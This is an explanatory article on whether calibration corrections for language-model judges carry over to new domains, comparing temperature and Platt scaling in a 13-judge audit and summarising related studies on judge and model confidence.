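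## Does calibration carry over when language models grade answers in new domains?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but people now also rely on the confidence of language models that grade answers. Developers cannot read every answer their systems produce, so they use a second language model, called a language-model judge, to score the answers. The judge is given the question, the answer and often a reference answer.

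If a judge's score is the probability that the answer is right, developers can accept high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person, as the clinic did with its X-rays. But a judge they checked on school maths may next have to grade summaries or computer code.

### Two ways to correct a judge's scores

Developers often have only the number that the judge writes down. To correct it, they convert the score s to log-odds, ln[s / (1 − s)], adjust that, and convert it back with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope a and adds an offset b:

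corrected score = σ(a × ln[s / (1 − s)] + b).

A score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.2. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which gives 0.75, while Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −1.1 gives 0.50. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever the temperature, but the same Platt scaling lowers it to 0.25. Platt scaling can therefore correct a judge that scores every answer too high, which temperature scaling can't do, but the offset b depends on how many answers were right in the source data.

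### An audit of 13 judges

In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections still work when the task changes. They took 40 questions from each of eight domains: school maths, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, yes-or-no questions about a passage, summaries of chats, programming, common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Two small language models each answered all 320 questions. In six domains, Afrin and Shihab graded answers by a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer matched the correct number or whether the program passed its official tests.

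Eight of the judges were open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, four were newer ones with 7 to 9 billion, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. Afrin and Shihab split each domain's questions into groups of 24 and 16. To test transfer from maths to summaries, for example, they fitted a correction on 24 maths answers and tested it on 24 summaries. The other 16 summaries represented the few labels a developer might collect in the new domain. They never used the same answer for both fitting and testing.

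Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, so each judge gives 56 transfers for each model's answers it grades. On the first model's answers, that makes 448 transfers for the first eight judges, 224 for the next four and 56 for Claude. The first eight also graded the second model's answers, which adds 448, for a total of 1,176. These transfers reuse the same few judges and questions, so they carry much less information than 1,176 separate experiments would. The confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole judges and whole domains.

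The prompt probably made the judges look worse than they were. It has judges rate "how correct" the answer is on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, so a judge could reasonably give 0.5 to a half-right answer, but in the audit 0.5 means an even chance of being right. The prompt also includes only the first 300 characters of each answer. Worked solutions to maths problems are often longer than that, so the cutoff can remove the final number, which decides the label.

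### What a few target labels are worth

The table shows the average Brier score on the target domain for the first eight judges and the first set of answers. A transfer counts as harmful if the corrected scores have a worse Brier score than the judge's original scores. The constant 0.5 is not one of the audit's methods, and its row comes from simple arithmetic.

| Correction | Brier score | Harmful transfers |
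|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Temperature, source labels | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt, source labels | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, labels from the seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Class-frequency correction (EM) | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt, 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| A constant 0.5 for every answer | 0.250 | |

Afrin and Shihab contrast the 34% harm rate for Platt scaling fitted on source labels with the 9% rate for temperature scaling fitted on 16 target labels. These methods differ in both the type of correction and the source of the labels. Using target labels instead of source labels cuts the harm rate from 34% to 12% for Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% for temperature scaling, and the intervals for those last two rates overlap almost completely.

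Platt scaling is riskier to transfer than temperature scaling because it has an offset. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the judge's scores had almost no effect and every answer got a confidence close to the share of right answers in the source domain. If that share was 10% and 70% of answers are right in the new domain, the Brier score there would be 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.57. A very high temperature also flattens the scores, but towards 0.5, where the Brier score is 0.25 whatever the share of right answers.

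The best result, from temperature scaling with 16 target labels, was on average only slightly better than ignoring the judge and giving every answer 0.5 (last row). Temperature scaling removed a great deal of overconfidence, but the small judges' scores contained little information about which answers were right. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 61% of the time.

The stronger judges gained less from source labels and ended up with better scores.

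| Judges | No correction | Platt, source labels | Platt, 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with 1–7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four with 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

Source-fitted Platt scaling did harm in 55% of transfers for the four mid-sized judges. It also made the average score worse for Claude, while using 16 labels from the target domain improved that average and harmed no transfers. One commercial judge and 320 answers are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern makes sense because a bad correction can do more damage to good scores than to poor ones.

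The main results held when Afrin and Shihab changed the set of answers, the wording of the prompt and the split of the questions. On the second model's answers, a temperature fitted on 16 target labels did harm in 5% of transfers, compared with 24% for Platt scaling fitted on source data. In each of ten random splits of the questions, the temperature did harm in at most 16% of transfers.

The audit's ECE figures deserve less weight because each test had only 24 answers, sorted into four bins of six. Fitting a temperature on target labels lowered the average ECE from 39% to 25%, but even a perfectly calibrated judge that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have an average ECE of about 16% in such a test by chance.

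### Does the accuracy gap predict harm?

The difference in accuracy between the two domains was not a reliable sign of a bad transfer. Afrin and Shihab estimated that difference from 16 labelled answers in each domain and compared it with the change in Brier score that source-fitted Platt scaling caused. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second model's answers it was 0.09, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.34.

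When the gap and the outcome used the same labels instead of separate ones, the correlation rose to 0.44, because a chance run of wrong answers in the test set then affected both.

The small samples probably make any real relationship look weaker than it is. An accuracy estimated from 16 answers can easily be off by 0.2, so many of the measured gaps must be far from the true ones. But a developer with only 16 labels has the same problem, so the gap is a poor guide for them.

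For both sets of answers, the judge's Brier score on the 16 target answers was a better predictor of its score after correction. This is unsurprising, since a judge that does badly on 16 summaries will probably do badly on 24 more. Like the accuracy gap, the Brier score requires target labels, which the developer could use to fit a correction instead.

### Why importance weighting changed nothing

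Afrin and Shihab also tried weighting the source answers by how closely their questions resembled those in the target domain. The average Brier score on the real transfers was 0.362 with or without the weights. They then built artificial transfers from the judges' real scores, with labels drawn from known probabilities, to find out whether the method or the data was at fault.

| Change between domains | Platt, no weights | Platt, estimated weights | Platt, true weights |
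|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, designed so that weights matter | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the first test, answers with low scores were right 75% of the time and answers with high scores 25% of the time. Most source answers had high scores and most target answers had low ones. Because the audit's Platt map could not slope downwards, its best fit gave every answer about the same probability. That probability fit the source answers without weights and the target answers with them, so the weighting code evidently worked.

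Weights made no difference under mild covariate shift, because an ordinary Platt map already fitted both domains. They also could not help under conditional shift, where the same score corresponded to a different probability in the target domain. In a separate label-shift test, the EM correction improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true class frequencies improved it to 0.173. On the real transfers, EM made the average Brier score worse, so a change in class frequencies can't be the whole explanation there.

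The weights failed on the real transfers because the questions in the two domains barely overlapped. The domain classifier, which used the words and word pairs in each question, usually told the domains apart perfectly, so after rescaling every source question had nearly the same weight. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which is normally a good sign but here means that the weights had almost no effect. A classifier that used a network's internal features might find more overlap, but this was not tested in the audit.

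### A certificate that rejects bad maps

Afrin and Shihab turn their lower bound, derived from the accuracy gap, into a test. They use labelled samples to estimate the gap and the two terms subtracted from it, then subtract an allowance for sampling error. If the result is above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.10, the developer can reject the map with at least 95% certainty, but a map that passes may still be badly calibrated.

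The allowance is 4ε for the source sample plus 2ε for the target sample, where

ε = √( ln[4(K + 1) / δ] / (2n) ).

Here n is the number of labels in the domain, K is the number of maps under test and δ is the accepted risk of error. The following figures are for six maps, δ = 0.05 and equal samples from both domains. The detection rates come from simulated domains in which the true calibration error was known.

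| Labels in each domain | Allowance | Bound needed before the allowance | Bad maps detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.94 | 1.04 (impossible) | 0% |
| 512 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2% |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 13% |

With 1,024 labels in each domain, the accuracy gap must exceed the two subtracted terms by 0.43 before the certificate rejects anything, so a map that is wrong by 0.30 throughout can still pass. With the 16 labels the audit had, the required excess rises to 2.67, and the certificate rejected none of the 2,688 combinations of map and transfer.

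A simpler test should do much better. It uses the mean-residual bound, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in the target domain. Estimating this gap requires no source labels, and the test needs an allowance of only 2ε. With 1,024 target labels, the allowance is 0.11, so the test would reject a map once the measured gap exceeded 0.21. The 13% therefore reflects the limits of this certificate more than the limits of what can be learned from 1,024 labels.

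Even with a better test, a developer who rejects a calibration map still needs a new one. Afrin and Shihab recommend using labels from the target domain to fit a new map, unless labels are plentiful and the developer needs a formal guarantee.

### Better probabilities, worse decisions

The audit also measured the average penalty when answers scoring at least 0.5 were accepted and each abstention on the rest carried a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven domains raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. It pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%.

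A correction can improve the Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. In an invented example, a judge gives every answer a score of 0.99, and 60% of the answers are right. Accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and rejecting any answer carries a loss of 0.50. The developer accepts every answer, for an average loss of 0.40. A map fitted on harder domains then lowers every score to 0.40. The Brier score improves from 0.39 to 0.28, but the new scores imply an expected loss of 0.60 from accepting an answer, so the developer rejects them all and the average loss rises to 0.50.

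In this example, the map's score is closer to the correct value than the judge's, but it falls on the other side of the threshold. A map calibrated in the new domain would have given 0.60, and the developer would have kept the answers. The audit's result therefore shows the risk of using partly corrected scores and fixed thresholds, and doesn't count against calibration itself.

The reported increase is also hard to explain fully. If accepting a wrong answer meant a loss of 1 and accepting a right one meant no loss, a developer who accepted 37% of answers could lose at most 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.69 per answer, which is less than 0.728. Either some mistakes lead to a loss of more than 1 or one of the figures is wrong.

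### Labels that came from another model

The labels are doubtful in two of the eight domains, chat summaries and common misconceptions. For these, the audit compared the wording of each answer with a reference and used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to label borderline cases. This appears to be the same model that wrote the first set of answers. It labeled 65% of the summaries, and a strict wording rule matched the final labels for only 32.5% of all summaries.

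Afrin and Shihab repeated the accuracy-gap analysis without these two domains and found a correlation of 0.29, close to the original 0.25, so the doubtful labels do not seem to explain that result. The labels could still affect the harm rates, which the audit reports only for all eight domains together.

### Other tests of judges

Larger judges are often overconfident too. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is right and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 63% of the time with an ECE of 26%, and o3-mini 74% of the time with an ECE of 16%. If the judges were overconfident at every confidence level, each model's ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence was then between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models, although their accuracy ranged from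 20% to 77%.

(An accuracy of 20% is odd when guessing would give 50%. The scoring may have demanded the same choice after the two answers swapped places, which would also inflate the ECE.)

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly does not reliably improve its calibration. Tian and colleagues asked each model ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as its confidence. This lowered DeepSeek-R1's ECE from about 12% to 7% but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 18% to 35%, presumably because Claude tended to repeat its mistakes.

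All of those tests used one benchmark, so they don't show whether calibration transfers. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) corrected a judge's confidence with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. They then applied the trained probe unchanged to two new benchmarks.

| ECE | JudgeBench, stated confidence | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated confidence | RewardBench, probe |
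|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 18.8% | 11.9% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 70B | 14.5% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.7% | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

The probe was better than stated confidence on JudgeBench and worse on RewardBench, both for these three judges and for three fine-tuned versions of them. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so the judges' usual high confidence was about right there and the probe's confidence was too low. Temperatures fitted on the source domain fail on image classifiers for a similar reason when accuracy differs between the two domains. JudgeBench has 620 cases and RewardBench about 3,000, so these results are firmer evidence about any one transfer than the audit's tests of 24 answers.

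Calibration can also transfer well. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), five language models used Platt maps to adjust how confident their answers sounded. Each map was fitted on one of three question sets, and applying it to either of the others reduced the average calibration error every time, by 12% to 62%. According to the paper, a map fitted on another set can even beat one fitted on the target set, provided that the model errs in the same direction on both. This fits the audit, where source-fitted Platt scaling did no harm in two-thirds of transfers. But a developer needs labels from the target domain to learn which way the model errs there.

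Calibration can fail to carry over even between similar domains. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, studied language models' confidence in their own answers on three sets of maths word problems. Confidence corrections fitted on one set often worked on another, but not in the reverse direction. Within a single set, about 50 labelled answers were often enough to fit a correction with isotonic regression, which uses a curve that never falls as the score rises.

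Small labelled samples also work almost as well as larger ones when judges give marks out of five. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways to map these marks onto human ratings, a less demanding goal than producing calibrated probabilities. Using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the average error by only 4.3%. The choice of dataset mattered more than the method, the judge or the number of labels. No method did well on BiGGen Bench, where the marking instructions change from one question to the next. Subasic and colleagues advise fitting a separate map for each task.

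### Stated confidence in stronger models

The best models now state their confidence quite accurately on some questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. It did not have the models grade other models' answers.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
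|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 8.6% |
| One human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.117 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 34.4% |

Five models had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because random guesses are predictably wrong. A model that is right 67% of the time and always reports 67% confidence would score 0.22, which is worse. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five but scores better than 0.22, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far worse than either baseline.

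Calibration also varied with the type of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books. It was slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A correction fitted on the puzzles would lower its confidence on questions like the one about the kiosk, where its confidence was already too low.

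A newer and much stronger model was badly overconfident on a task at the edge of its abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give its probability of settling each one. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it settled only nine of the conjectures, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time.

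The selection makes this a hard test, because a list of problems that a model predicts it will solve will include many for which its forecasts are too high. The forecasts still had some value for ranking. When a conjecture that the model settled was compared with one that it did not, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, though with only nine successes the true figure could be barely better than chance. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to choose which problems to try first.
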